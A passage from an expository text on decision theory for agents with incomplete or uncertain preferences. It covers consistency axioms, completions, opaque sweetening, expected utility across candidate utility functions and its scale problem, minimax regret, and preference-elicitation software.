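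This remains true if a is slightly more likely than the others to be valuable. Suppose the chances are 34% for a and 33% each for b and c. With the outside option worth 3/32, the ranking b, c, a has an expected gain of about 0.341, compared with 0.336 for a, b, c. So the agent should rank a last, even though it is the most likely to be best. The effect is small here and disappears once a's chance exceeds about 34.6%, but it shows that the ranking most likely to match the options' true values isn't always the best one to follow.

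An agent that knows some of its preferences should respect them. If the agent with the four flats knows that A will bring a higher gain than C, it should never take C from a menu that includes A, because taking A would raise its average gain whatever the other flats were worth. Gossner and Kuzmics argue that a strict ranking remains optimal for an agent with low risk aversion even when it has some idea which options are better. Given both points, the agent should follow one of the completions of what it knows.

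The theorem therefore gives an agent a reason to choose consistently, but no reason to believe that the ranking it follows matches its own preferences. If c is the valuable colour, the contestant who follows a, b, c has the worst possible record, and the only benefit of having followed a ranking is being able to leave. Gossner and Kuzmics describe such an agent as having "preferences for preferences" without knowing which are right. In the version published in the *International Economic Review* in 2019, they write that the optimal rule "can be rationalized" by strict preferences, which does not imply that the agent has them.

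Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can determine whether choices are consistent only by referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The theorem fits this view, because the case for following a ranking comes from the agent's desire for gains and its attitude to risk. With a different attitude to risk, the same desire can justify cyclic choices.

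The argument also assumes that there is a gain to learn about. An agent with incomplete preferences might never be able to compare its results with the outside option, and then it could not use that option as the model requires.

### Trying out a rule and seeing only its average

In the main model, an agent that takes the outside option loses nothing by having followed a bad rule first. Gossner and Kuzmics also consider an agent that must accept the results of its rule for a trial period before it can leave. Since all rules have the same expected gain during the trial, an agent with low risk aversion should still follow a strict ranking, but the advantage is smaller. With three colours and an outside option of 0.4, a risk-neutral agent that gives the trial half the total weight gains about 0.044 by following the ranking, instead of 0.089.

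The advantage also depends on making many choices. If the contestant takes only one ball, the ranking and the cycle both have a 1/3 chance of picking the valuable colour, so neither is better. With two baskets, each equally likely to contain any of the three pairs, and an outside option of 0.4 per ball, the ranking yields an expected 0.541 per ball and the cycle 0.511. As the number of baskets grows, luck in the baskets evens out, so the contestant has less variation to exploit by using the outside option. Both figures therefore fall, but the ranking's falls only to 0.489, while the cycle's falls to 0.4. Gossner and Kuzmics show that strict rankings also remain optimal for an agent with low risk aversion that must decide after a limited trial whether to keep its rule, provided the trial is long enough.

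In the model, the agent cannot revise its rule after seeing the average. A contestant who followed the ranking a, b, c through many baskets could work out which colour was valuable, because the average would be close to 2/3 if it was a, 1/3 if it was b and 0 if it was c. If the contestant could then adopt a new rule for more baskets, they could put that colour first and earn 2/3 per ball. A contestant who followed the cycle would learn nothing from the average, which would be close to 1/3 whichever colour was valuable. Allowing the agent to revise its rule would therefore make it more useful to start with a ranking, as long as the agent saw only the average.

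If the contestant could see what each ball was worth, the ranking would lose this advantage, because the contestant would soon identify the valuable colour with either rule. An agent that learns about options one at a time may even have reason to choose inconsistently. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who knows how much she likes the bus but has never tried Uber. She takes the bus when she does not expect to face the choice again, but when she learns that she will face it several more times, she takes an Uber to find out whether she likes it.

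## Picking among options that nothing known rules out

An agent that fixes a completion has to rank options it may never face. It could instead wait for each menu, rule out any option it knows is worse than another on that menu, and take one of the rest. Sen calls this maximization, as distinct from optimization, which means taking an option at least as good as every other. On the menu of flats A and B, the agent can maximize by taking either flat, but it can't optimize because it doesn't know that either is at least as good as the other.

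The difference matters most when failing to choose is the worst outcome. In a well-known example, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it has no reason to prefer either. If the donkey can't compare the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are undominated, whereas starving is dominated because it is worse than eating from either one. If an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle, every finite menu has an undominated option, so a maximizing agent always has something to choose.

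*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) denies that a choice is justified just because nothing rules it out. It argues that an agent whose incomplete preferences leave no best option faces a hard choice, one with no rationally justified answer. An agent with partly known preferences can still give a more modest defense of maximization. Its true ranking places every dominated option below something else on the menu, so ruling out dominated options never eliminates the best one. But maximization gives the agent no reason to choose one remaining option over another.

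### Properties alpha and beta

Sen split the consistency that a ranking produces into two properties. Both concern the options, possibly several, that an agent would be willing to take from a menu.

- **Alpha:** if the agent would take x from a menu, it would also take x from any smaller menu that contains x.
- **Beta:** if the agent would take either x or y from a menu, then from any larger menu that includes the first, it would take either of them or neither.

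For example, if the fastest runner in the world is Kenyan, that runner is also the fastest in Kenya, as alpha requires. If two runners tie as the fastest in Kenya and one of them is the fastest in the world, beta requires the other to be the world's fastest too.

Together, alpha and beta imply WARP. Suppose an agent would take x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contain both options. By alpha, it would take either one from the menu of x and y alone. By beta, if it would take one of them from the second menu, it would also take the other. It would take y from that menu, so it would also take x.

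The set of undominated options always satisfies alpha, because removing options from a menu can't introduce a better one. But it can violate beta. Suppose an agent choosing among flats A, B and C knows only that A is better than C. B and C are both undominated when they are the only options, but adding A rules out only C.

| Menu | Undominated flats |
|---|---|
| A, B | A, B |
| A, C | A |
| B, C | B, C |
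| A, B, C | A, B |

The agent would take either B or C when they are the only options. Adding A rules out C but not B, which violates beta. These choices also violate WARP, for the same reason as those of the traveller who could compare Amsterdam with Brussels but could not rank Korea against either.

According to *Optimization and Beyond*, Sen also suggested treating undominated options as if they were equally good. This works for a single menu, but applying it across menus would create ties that no single ranking can contain together.

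### A weaker axiom that maximization satisfies

Here, x beats y if the agent never takes y when x is available. WARP requires every option the agent would take from a menu to beat every option it rejects. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok propose the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority, which requires only that each rejected option lose to at least one option the agent would take. If the agent would take A or B from a menu of A, B and C, it can reject C because A beats it, even though B does not. Lombardi's *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?* connects the axiom to a standard under which nothing on the menu dominates a chosen option and each rejected option is dominated by at least one chosen option.

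A maximizing agent satisfies this axiom if it has first taken the transitive closure of what it knows. Suppose it has recorded that x is better than y and y is better than z, but has not concluded that x is better than z. It would then accept z when the only alternative is x. When all three are available, it would reject y because of x and z because of y, leaving only x. Since x does not beat z, the agent violates even the weaker axiom.

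The axiom allows an observer to tell indecision from indifference. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, define two things as equal in value if neither is better and both compare the same way with every other thing. If an agent would take either of two options, the observer can therefore compare each with the other options. The agent with the flats would take either A or B, but A beats C and B does not. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, B would beat C too.

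This test requires the observer to know every option the agent would accept, since one pick from each menu isn't enough. It also fails in the extreme case, because an agent that could compare nothing would accept every option on every menu, as would an agent that was indifferent between all of them.

### What coin tosses do to a record

An agent usually has to take exactly one option, and its picks can violate alpha even if the set of options it would accept does not. For instance, it might pick B from A, B and C, and later pick C from B and C. Both picks are undominated, but no strict ranking would produce both.

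Suppose the agent tosses a coin for each of the four open pairs of flats and sticks to the results. Of the 16 equally likely patterns, only six are transitive, one for each completion, so the agent has a 37.5% chance of choosing consistently from pairs. Each of the five larger menus has exactly two undominated flats. If the agent also tosses a coin for each of these menus, there are nine tosses and 512 patterns. Only six of those patterns fit a ranking, so the chance of consistency falls to about 1.2%.

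Ten options with no known comparisons form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of choice, or about 35 trillion. Only 10! of them, or 3,628,800, are transitive. If a coin toss decides each pair, the chance of a transitive pattern is 10!/2⁴⁵, about one in ten million. With three options the chance is 3/4, so consistent choices over a few options are weak evidence that an agent is following a ranking.

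These inconsistencies can involve real mistakes. If the agent faces only the menus {A, D} and {B, C}, any pair of picks will fit some ranking. But the agent has a one in four chance of picking D and then C, and those two picks together contradict what it knows about the rents.

### Remembering how earlier picks went

The agent can avoid the problem by remembering a single order and always taking the undominated option that comes first in it. If it knows no comparisons, any order will do. Otherwise the order should agree with the comparisons it knows. An agent that used the order C, B, A, D would take C over B and B over A, but A over C because it knows that A is better, and these choices form a cycle. Ten of the 24 possible orders of the flats produce a cycle. An order that agrees with the known comparisons is a completion, and it never produces a cycle because using it to pick among undominated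 options gives the same record as following it from the start.

The agent can build the order as it chooses, rather than writing it all down in advance. After each choice, it can add to its list that the chosen option ranks above everything else on the menu, and then update the closure. This never creates a cycle, because the agent never picks an option that something else on the menu already ranks above. For example, if it picks D over A, the only completion left is B, D, A, C, so it will pick B if it later has to choose between B and C.

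*Choices without preferences* (2025) defends arbitrary but coherent policies as a way to act on incomplete preferences. It divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of implementation, which concerns how to act on the preferences one has. The agent with the flats should keep a similar division in its list. It knows that it prefers B to D, but it has only decided to rank D above A, and it should give up that decision if it later discovers that it prefers A.

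### Undominated, or best under some completion

Maximization permits any undominated option. A different test permits an option only if some completion puts it at the top of the menu. The two tests give the same result for the flats because, if the agent knows of nothing on the menu better than a certain flat, it can always build a completion that puts that flat above the rest.

The tests can disagree when the agent has to choose between utility functions. Suppose it has two candidates and knows it prefers one option to another only if both functions agree. Three options have utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with the first function's value listed first. None dominates another, so maximization permits all three. But if the agent weights the functions by w and 1 − w, the options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two is always worth 5 or more, so the third is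 never best.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that excludes the third option. As *Optimization and Beyond* explains, Levi's agent has several permissible utility functions, and every weighted average of them is also permissible. The agent may choose any option that is best under at least one permissible function, including the averages. If the third option had utilities of (6, 6), Levi's rule would allow it, because it would be best whenever the weight w was between 0.4 and 0.6. A test that used only the two original functions would still exclude it.

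A coin toss gives one reason to exclude (4, 4). Tossing a fair coin between the first two options has an expected utility of 5 under both functions, so the agent knows it is better than (4, 4). The option (4, 4) is undominated only because this lottery isn't on the menu, and an agent with a coin can add it. The same argument gives no reason to exclude (6, 6), because no lottery between the first two options is better under both functions.

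### Opaque sweetening

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers an agent that has no preference between two items, X and Y, even if one of them comes with a dollar. The agent does prefer X with a dollar (X+) to X alone, and Y with a dollar (Y+) to Y alone. These four options have the same structure as the four flats.

In a puzzle that Hare built on these preferences, a coin toss decides which of two opaque boxes contains X and which contains Y. A second toss decides which box also gets a dollar. The agent sees the dollar go into the right-hand box and can take either box.

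| Choice | If X is in the right box | If Y is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | X+ | Y+ |
| Left box | Y | X |

Hare finds strong arguments on both sides. The agent seems free to take the left box, because if it could see inside the boxes, it would have no preference between them, whichever one held X. But the right box offers an even chance of X+ or Y+, while the left offers only an even chance of X or Y. These are the same prospects the agent would face if it could take a single box, equally likely to contain X or Y, with or without a dollar, and in that case it would clearly have to take the dollar.

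Hare leans towards a rule called prospectism, under which an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility under some completion. In every completion, the right box is better by

½[u(X+) − u(X)] + ½[u(Y+) − u(Y)],

which is positive because both differences are. Prospectism therefore requires the agent to take the right box.

Bales and colleagues reject this result. They propose a principle called Competitiveness, which says that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Taking the left box meets this condition, because the agent doesn't consider Y worse than X+, or X worse than Y+. Refusing the dollar in the one-box case doesn't meet it, because the agent would then get X instead of X+ or Y instead of Y+. They conclude that the two cases differ even though their prospects are the same.

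They also reply to the argument that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and there is no reason to take the left. In their counterexample, a charity offers someone two boxes, one containing a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decided which voucher went in which box. The right box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, the suit voucher went in the right box and the charity added a suit to each box. The person can't compare the vouchers, but would much rather have casual clothes and a suit than anything that includes the suit voucher.

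Only the left box offers a chance of getting both casual clothes and a suit. The chances of getting each voucher and the suit, considered separately, are the same for both boxes, so that comparison makes the dollar seem like the only difference. One therefore has to compare whole outcomes, which undermines the argument from the dollar. Prospectism is unaffected because it already compares whole outcomes. It permits the left box here, since some completions make the preferred combination valuable enough.

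Another objection concerns the odds. Suppose that if a die lands on six, the right box contains X+ and the left box contains Y. Otherwise, the right box contains Y+ and the left box contains X. Prospectism now permits either box, because if X is worth much more than Y, the left box's 5/6 chance of X is better than the right box's 1/6 chance of X+. In the case with one box, however, the agent should take the dollar whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues argue that prospectism therefore doesn't match the intuition that was meant to support it. But a defender of prospectism can reply that the odds ought to matter when they give one box a better chance of an item that may be much more valuable.

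Others have sided with Hare about the original boxes. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues that an agent should use stochastic dominance even if it can't compare some outcomes. Roughly, one lottery dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. The right box meets this condition. *Hard Choices Made Harder* develops a related impossibility result, that no decision theory for agents with such preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

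The case for the left box is much weaker if the agent has a ranking that it only partly knows. Looking inside the boxes would leave it unsure which item it prefers, but it would still have a preference. One of the completions is its true ranking of lotteries, and every completion favours the right box, so the agent already knows it prefers the right box. In the same way, the agent with the flats knows it prefers an even chance of A or B to an even chance of C or D. If the agent instead has no further preference between X and Y to discover, Competitiveness is harder to dismiss.

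### Intransitive choices that do no harm

Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that cycles need not count against a way of choosing. An agent may be unable to make some judgements about its own welfare, so preferences in that sense may be incomplete. Preferences defined as whatever the agent chooses are complete, but a sequence of choices can be intransitive without leaving the agent worse off. Mandler defended such choices earlier in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

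An agent can protect itself by keeping what it has unless it is offered something clearly better. Suppose the agent with the flats lives in C and turns down B because it can't tell whether B is better. At another time it lives in B and turns down A for the same reason. At a third it lives in C and accepts A. These choices form a cycle of C over B, B over A, and A over C, but the agent has never moved to a flat it knew to be worse than one it had lived in.

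An agent that moved whenever an offer was not clearly worse could harm itself. It might move from A to B and then from B to C, ending up in the same city at a higher rent. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, says that agents without preference judgements put the goals they can identify at risk if they choose arbitrarily. On this view, the tendency to stick with the status quo, which behavioural economists often treat as a bias, can be a sensible precaution. A series of bad trades can also become a money pump, which an agent can block in ways other than sticking with the status quo.

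Mandler's argument shows that a record can be harmless without being rationalizable. One could make the record rationalizable by treating "staying in C" and "moving to C" as different options, much as one could redescribe Erna's last apple. But the rule works only when there is a status quo, and an agent whose lease has ended may not have one. The rule also makes the agent's choices depend on where it started. An agent whose true ranking puts B first could stay in A indefinitely, because it never learns that moving would be better.

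### Preferences to defend and preferences to act on

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe an agent with two preference relations. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective one should be complete because the agent will eventually have to decide. Gilboa and colleagues worry that an expert who gave a decision maker only the objective relation might be appalled by the choices it allowed.

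They compare an agent choosing between A and B to a civil court rather than a criminal one. A criminal court can acquit by default whenever the evidence falls short of proof, but a civil court has no obvious default and must decide for one side, even if the reasons are weaker.

In their model, the agent knows its utility function but not the probabilities of events, so it considers a set of probability distributions. It objectively prefers one option to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set. It subjectively prefers the first if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the second's.

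An agent that is unsure of its utility function could use the same rule if the candidate functions share a common scale. If three options have utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under two candidate functions, their lowest utilities are 0, 0 and 4. The agent would choose the third option, even though no weighting of the two functions makes it best. If the agent could toss a coin between the first two options, it would prefer the toss, because that has an expected utility of 5 under both functions.

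The rule gives the agent a complete and transitive relation, but that relation violates independence. The rule ranks the first two options, (10, 0) and (0, 10), as equally good, so independence requires that they remain equally good when each is mixed equally with (0, 10). But the mixtures have utilities of (5, 5) and (0, 10), and the rule favours (5, 5). The rule can also tie options that the agent can compare, such as (10, 0) and (5, 0), although the first is never worse and may be better. An agent that wants a faithful record has to break such ties using the comparisons it knows.

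*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) shows that giving up transitivity can preserve independence. The paper's agent may choose one option over another if the first has at least as high an expected utility under at least one of the distributions. This lets it choose from any pair, but its choices can form a cycle. In one example, a consumer always takes 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine over 3 cans and 10 bottles, but can't compare either with 20 cans and 6 bottles. The consumer may take the 3-can bundle over the 20-can bundle, and the 20-can bundle over the 4-can bundle. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) describes the same trade-off. Requiring every distribution to agree preserves transitivity but not completeness, and requiring only one does the reverse.

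A remembered completion avoids this trade-off for the flats, and an agent can choose a completion for lotteries that also satisfies independence. However, some of the comparisons in a completion are arbitrary, and Gilboa and colleagues show how these can spread through an agent's reasoning. In their example, an adviser reminds a decision maker that f is better than g and that she chose g over h last week, then concludes that she should prefer f to h. If she chose g by a coin toss, this reasoning keeps her choices consistent but gives no evidence that f is better than h.

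## Weighing the preferences one might have

An agent that picks among undominated options uses only the comparisons it is certain of, but it may also have beliefs about the other comparisons. It may think that it probably prefers flat A to flat B, or that if it prefers B, the preference is strong. Decision theory has a standard way to use such beliefs when they concern facts. For example, someone who doesn't know whether it will rain can weight each outcome of carrying an umbrella by its probability. Schulz (2020), in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, argues that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in decisions as uncertainty about facts.

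This assumes that a rational agent can be unsure what it prefers. Schulz adapts an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about gradual change. If an agent's preference for a over b slowly turns into a preference for b over a, at some point the agent can reasonably be unsure which preference it has. Defining preferences by what the agent would choose does not avoid this, because an agent can also be unsure what it would choose.

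To apply the proposal, the agent lists the utility functions it might have, gives each a probability, and values an option x at

V(x) = P(u₁)u₁(x) + P(u₂)u₂(x) + … + P(uₙ)uₙ(x).

Boutilier (2003) calls this quantity "expected expected utility" because each candidate function may already average over a lottery's outcomes.

Acting on whichever preference is more likely is simpler, but it ignores how strong the preferences are. In one of Schulz's examples, Katherine is deciding whether to have another child. Suppose there is a 55% chance that she slightly prefers to have one and a 45% chance that she strongly prefers not to. Schulz notes that in such a case the risk of going against the strong preference could outweigh the higher probability of the slight one.

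Acting on the more likely preference in each pair can also produce a cycle. Suppose an agent thinks its ranking of three cities is equally likely to be x > y > z, y > z > x, or z > x > y. For each pair, it is then two-thirds sure of one preference: x over y, y over z, and z over x.

### Expected value on a fixed scale

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 55% chance that its utility function is u₁ and a 45% chance that it is u₂. For now, assume that a unit of utility means the same under both.

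| Option | u₁ | u₂ | Expected utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 4.65 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 3 |
| R | 0 | 9 | 4.05 | 0 |
| S | −100 | 4 | −53.2 | −100 |

Each option has one expected utility, whatever else is on the menu. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility therefore follows a single ranking: P, R, Q, S. It takes P over Q on every menu that contains both, because P's expected utility is 4.65 and Q's is 3.9. Its record is also faithful if every candidate function respects what the agent knows. For example, both functions rank Q above S, so any weighted average of them does too.

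The agent can be certain that this is not its true ranking, which is P, Q, R, S under u₁ and R, Q, S, P under u₂. On the eleven menus of two or more options, the agent's choices differ from the best choices under u₁ twice and from those under u₂ seven times, so it should expect 4.25 mistakes. If it followed u₁, it would make either no mistakes or nine, for an average of 4.05. Maximizing expected utility leads to slightly more mistakes here, but the agent loses less utility in total.

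Schulz suggests there may also be a long-run argument for the formula, because an agent that makes many choices will gain close to the expected amount. The argument works only if the uncertainties are largely independent. If the agent's true function is u₂, it is u₂ in every choice, so if the agent takes P a thousand times, it gets 3 each time, not an average near 4.65. The argument is more promising for an agent with many unrelated doubts about its tastes.

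The formula also ignores any effect an action has on the agent's preferences. Someone who moves to a city may come to like it because they live there. Schulz acknowledges this limit and suggests that, if it causes problems, one could borrow from theories of choice that allow actions and facts to depend on each other.

Agents can also be unsure about their attitude to risk. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2019) shows that "expected value" can then mean different things. Suppose an agent considers two valuations equally likely to be its own. Both assign 10 to one outcome and 0 to another. One assigns 5 to an even lottery between them, and the other, which is extremely risk-averse, assigns it 0. If the agent averages these two values, the lottery is worth 2.5, less than a sure outcome worth 4. If it averages the values of the final outcomes instead, the lottery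 is worth 5, and its uncertainty about its attitude to risk has no effect. The two methods always give the same result if every valuation assigns lotteries their expected utility.

### The scale problem

Multiplying all of a utility function's values by the same positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, including those between lotteries. But if the agent doubles u₂, the expected utilities of P, Q and R become 6, 6.15 and 8.1, so Q now beats P, and R beats both. Boutilier warns that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive in this way to the precise representation of each function. Adding a constant to a function has no such effect, because it changes the expected utility of every option by the same amount.

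The choice of scale matters as much as the probabilities. Doubling u₂ changes the ranking exactly as raising its probability from 45% to about 62% would. Any fixed scale still gives the agent a ranking, so its record is rationalizable. But the agent can't say its beliefs support that ranking unless it has a reason for the scale.

If we fix the scale with something the agent values under every candidate, its choice can depend on which thing we use as the unit, even when both units seem natural. Suppose the agent with the four flats must choose between A, which has a low rent, and D, which has a high rent but is in the second city. It thinks living in the second city is worth either four times as much to it as the lower rent or a quarter as much, with equal probability. If the lower rent counts as 1 under both candidates, the city is worth 4 or 0.25, which averages 2.125, so the agent should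 take D. If the city counts as 1 under both, the lower rent is worth 0.25 or 4, which also averages 2.125, so the agent should take A.

Schulz offers two replies to the scale problem. The first largely follows the philosopher Jacob Ross, who pointed out that attitudes such as disappointment can be warranted to different degrees. If missing R would warrant more disappointment under u₂ than missing P would under u₁, the agent learns something about how the two functions compare. The second, less committal reply is that one person evaluates all the options from a single standpoint. Someone unsure whether she prefers an option greatly or only slightly seems to have both possibilities on one scale already. This reply is most convincing when the candidates differ only in how strong a preference is. It's less clear that it helps when they differ over what matters, as they do with the city and the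 rent.

Another reply is that the scale is itself a preference, which the agent can settle. The agent can imagine a fair coin that decides whether u₁ or u₂ is its true function. It then asks whether it would rather get P instead of Q if the coin picks u₁, or Q instead of P if the coin picks u₂. If it is indifferent, the gap of 3 between P and Q under u₁ must count as much as the gap of 2 under u₂, so it should multiply u₂ by 1.5. With the original probabilities, this puts R first, P second and Q third. If the agent can make enough of these comparisons, and they satisfy the usual axioms for lotteries, they determine the whole scale.

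The agent may not know this preference either. It can't simply average over the scales it considers possible, because the average depends on which function it holds fixed, just as the comparison between A and D depended on the unit. It may have to adopt a scale as it would adopt a completion, without a reason to choose it over others.

An agent could also decline to settle on one scale. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross propose that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to permissible preferences. If every scale for u₁ and u₂ counts as permissible, an agent choosing from P, Q and R may take P or R but not Q, because Q isn't best on any scale. An agent that varied its choices among permissible options would face the same problem as one that tossed coins between undominated options. Its choices would fit a ranking only if it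 remembered its earlier ones.

### Desires under a supposition

The same problem arises in ethics when someone is unsure which moral theory is correct. A prominent proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of the values that the theories give an option, weighted by the probability of each theory. Riedener (2015) proves a theorem supporting a similar rule for uncertainty about what makes outcomes better. The theorem assumes that the competing views are precisely comparable, though Riedener also extends it to views that are not.

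Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner torn between two views about whom to help. On the first, which the winner thinks is 40% likely to be right, donating to an effective charity is worth 1,000 and giving to family is worth 10. On the second, the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The charity therefore has the higher expected value, 424 to 40. Dividing all the first view's values by 100 doesn't change what that view recommends, but it gives the family the higher expected value, about 36 to 28.

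Makins traces this problem and two others to taking values directly from the theories. Some theories, such as the Ten Commandments, supply no numbers. Others put so much at stake that they decide the matter even when the agent is almost certain they are false, which philosophers call swamping. Makins proposes that the agent instead ask how much it desires each option, supposing the theory is true. The agent then averages the strengths of these desires, which are all on one scale. It can do this even for theories without numbers, and a theory with extreme stakes need not produce equally extreme desires.

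Richard Bradley argues that we can't compare desires across suppositions. On his view, a supposition is the standpoint from which someone evaluates options, so we can compare two options supposing sun, but not one option supposing sun with another supposing rain. Makins replies that Bradley himself describes finding the beach desirable if it is sunny but not if it is rainy, which seems to be such a comparison. We also compare beliefs across suppositions. For example, we can sensibly ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

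The remedy works less well for an agent that is unsure of its preferences. Makins's lottery winner doesn't know which moral view is right, but can consult their own desires to see how much each view would move them. An agent choosing between P and Q would have to ask how much it would desire P if its desires were those described by u₁. It would be setting the scale with the same desires it is unsure about. Makins gives the agent some reason to think a common scale exists, but the agent still has to find it.

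### Uncertainty about how to weigh

Even with a common scale, an agent may doubt that it should average. It might think it should be more cautious about its own preferences than about the weather, without being sure how cautious. It then needs a rule for handling this new uncertainty, and it may be unsure about that rule too. The objection is that this regress never ends, so the agent never gets an answer.

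The regress is harmless if all the rules the agent takes seriously permit the same option. If they don't, following it upwards can lead the agent to choose by a rule it has always thought was probably wrong. Suppose that at every level, the agent is 90% confident in averaging and 10% confident in looking only at the lowest value. An option with utilities of 10 and 0 under two equally likely candidates is worth 5 by the first rule and 0 by the second. At the next level, averaging those values gives 4.5, and the lowest is still 0. The average then falls to 4.05, 3.645 and so on towards 0. An option worth 4 under both candidates stays at 4 throughout, so the agent would end up choosing it, as if it cared only about the lowest value.

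A defender of expected value can point out that the same regress arises for uncertainty about the world. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could doubt their rule for weighing the chance of rain, and we don't usually conclude that they can't choose rationally. One can also treat the agent's attitude to uncertainty about its preferences as another preference to settle, like the scale. This doesn't prove that the agent has settled it correctly. But deliberating longer is also a choice, so at some point the agent has to act on a rule it hasn't fully justified. A fixed rule of averaging on a fixed scale is enough for the agent's record of choices to fit a ranking.

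### Minimax regret

Some agents can list the utility functions they might have but have no basis for giving them probabilities. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes a common rule for this situation:

1. For each candidate function, find the highest utility available on the menu. An option's regret under that function is the amount by which it falls short.
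2. Find each option's largest regret under any candidate.
3. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

This is the minimax regret rule. Leonard Savage originally suggested but did not endorse it, according to Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

When only P and Q are available, P has a regret of 0 under u₁ and 2 under u₂, and Q has a regret of 3 under u₁ and 0 under u₂. P's largest regret is 2 and Q's is 3, so the agent takes P. Adding R raises the best available utility under u₂ from 5 to 9. P's largest regret is now 6, Q's is 4 and R's is 6, so the agent takes Q.

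This reversal violates alpha, because the agent takes Q from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. It therefore also violates WARP, and no ranking fits both choices. The choices satisfy beta trivially, since the agent never accepts two options from the same menu.

Q is also an odd choice because a fair coin toss between P and R is as good under u₁ and better under u₂. The toss has an expected utility of 3 under u₁ and 6 under u₂. If the agent can add the toss to the menu, minimax regret favours it, because its largest regret is only 3.

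The agent could restore consistency by always measuring regret against the best of all four options, even those not on the menu. The largest regrets would then be fixed at 6 for P, 4 for Q, 6 for R and 106 for S, which gives a ranking. But the agent would choose Q over P even when they were the only options, because of how much better R would have been under u₂. It is hard to see why an agent should give up an available option to reduce its regret about one it could not have had.

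### Rescaling to the menu

An agent that does have probabilities might try to solve the scale problem by rescaling each function so that the worst option on the menu is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The original units then no longer matter. The table compares this method with the other two.

| Menu | Highest expected utility on the original scale | Minimax regret | Highest expected utility after rescaling |
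|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | P | P | P |
| P, Q, R | P | Q | P |
| P, Q, S | P | P | Q |
| P, Q, R, S | P | Q | R |

With only P and Q, each candidate assigns 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so P wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding S stretches the range of u₁ from 3 to 106, which shrinks the difference between P and Q under u₁ to about 0.03. Under u₂, Q is still worth 1 and P 0, so Q now wins by about 0.98 to 0.55. Like the reversal under minimax regret, this reversal violates alpha and therefore WARP.

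In this case, the agent already knows that the option causing the reversal is worse than Q. The agent could remove such options before rescaling, but that would not always help. If S had a utility of 6 under u₂ instead of 4, neither P nor Q would dominate it, and adding it would still make the agent switch from P to Q.

Rescaling just once, over all the options the agent might ever face, prevents reversals because the scale then stays the same. But the agent has to decide which options to include, and the ranking can depend on that decision. If it rescales over P, Q and R, it ranks P first, R second and Q third. Adding S, an option that no one would choose, changes the order to R, Q, P.

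### Worst-case utility

A very cautious agent could value each option at the lowest utility that any candidate gives it. On the original scale, P and Q tie at 3, followed by R at 0 and S at −100. These values don't depend on the menu, so the agent has a ranking, although it needs a fixed way to break the tie.

Worst-case utility breaks the independence axiom, as the earlier example of (10, 0) and (0, 10) showed. The agent values those two options equally but would pay to toss a coin between them.

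Worst-case utility is also more sensitive to the choice of scale. If the agent adds 10 to every value of u₂, u₂ still represents the same preferences, and the recommendations of expected utility and minimax regret don't change. But the lowest utility of P is now 6 and that of Q is 3, so they no longer tie.

Certainty equivalents avoid these problems of scale when the options are lotteries over money. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the agent considers as good as the lottery. An even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $50 for an agent whose utility is the amount of money, and $25 for one whose utility is the square root of that amount. Doubling either utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change these figures. An agent unsure which function it had could value the lottery at $25, and would then prefer a sure $30.

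### Why decision software uses these rules

Researchers use both regret and worst-case rules in preference elicitation, where software asks people about their preferences to recommend a decision. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) consider tasks such as configuring a product with many features. They point out that users may lack the ability or patience to specify a full utility function, and that the software often needs only a small part of one to find a good option.

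Their software starts with upper and lower bounds on the user's utilities and finds the option that minimizes maximum regret within those bounds. If that regret is too high, it asks the user a question that will tighten the bounds, then recalculates. One of their strategies, "halve largest gap", reduces the uncertainty evenly and has the best theoretical guarantees. Another, "current solution", concentrates on the parts of the utility function relevant to the decision, and it worked much better in their experiments.

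In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage study choices between lotteries by considering every utility function that meets given criteria, such as representing risk aversion or ranking some lotteries above others. They show how to find the option with the highest worst-case utility or worst-case certainty equivalent with a practical amount of computation.

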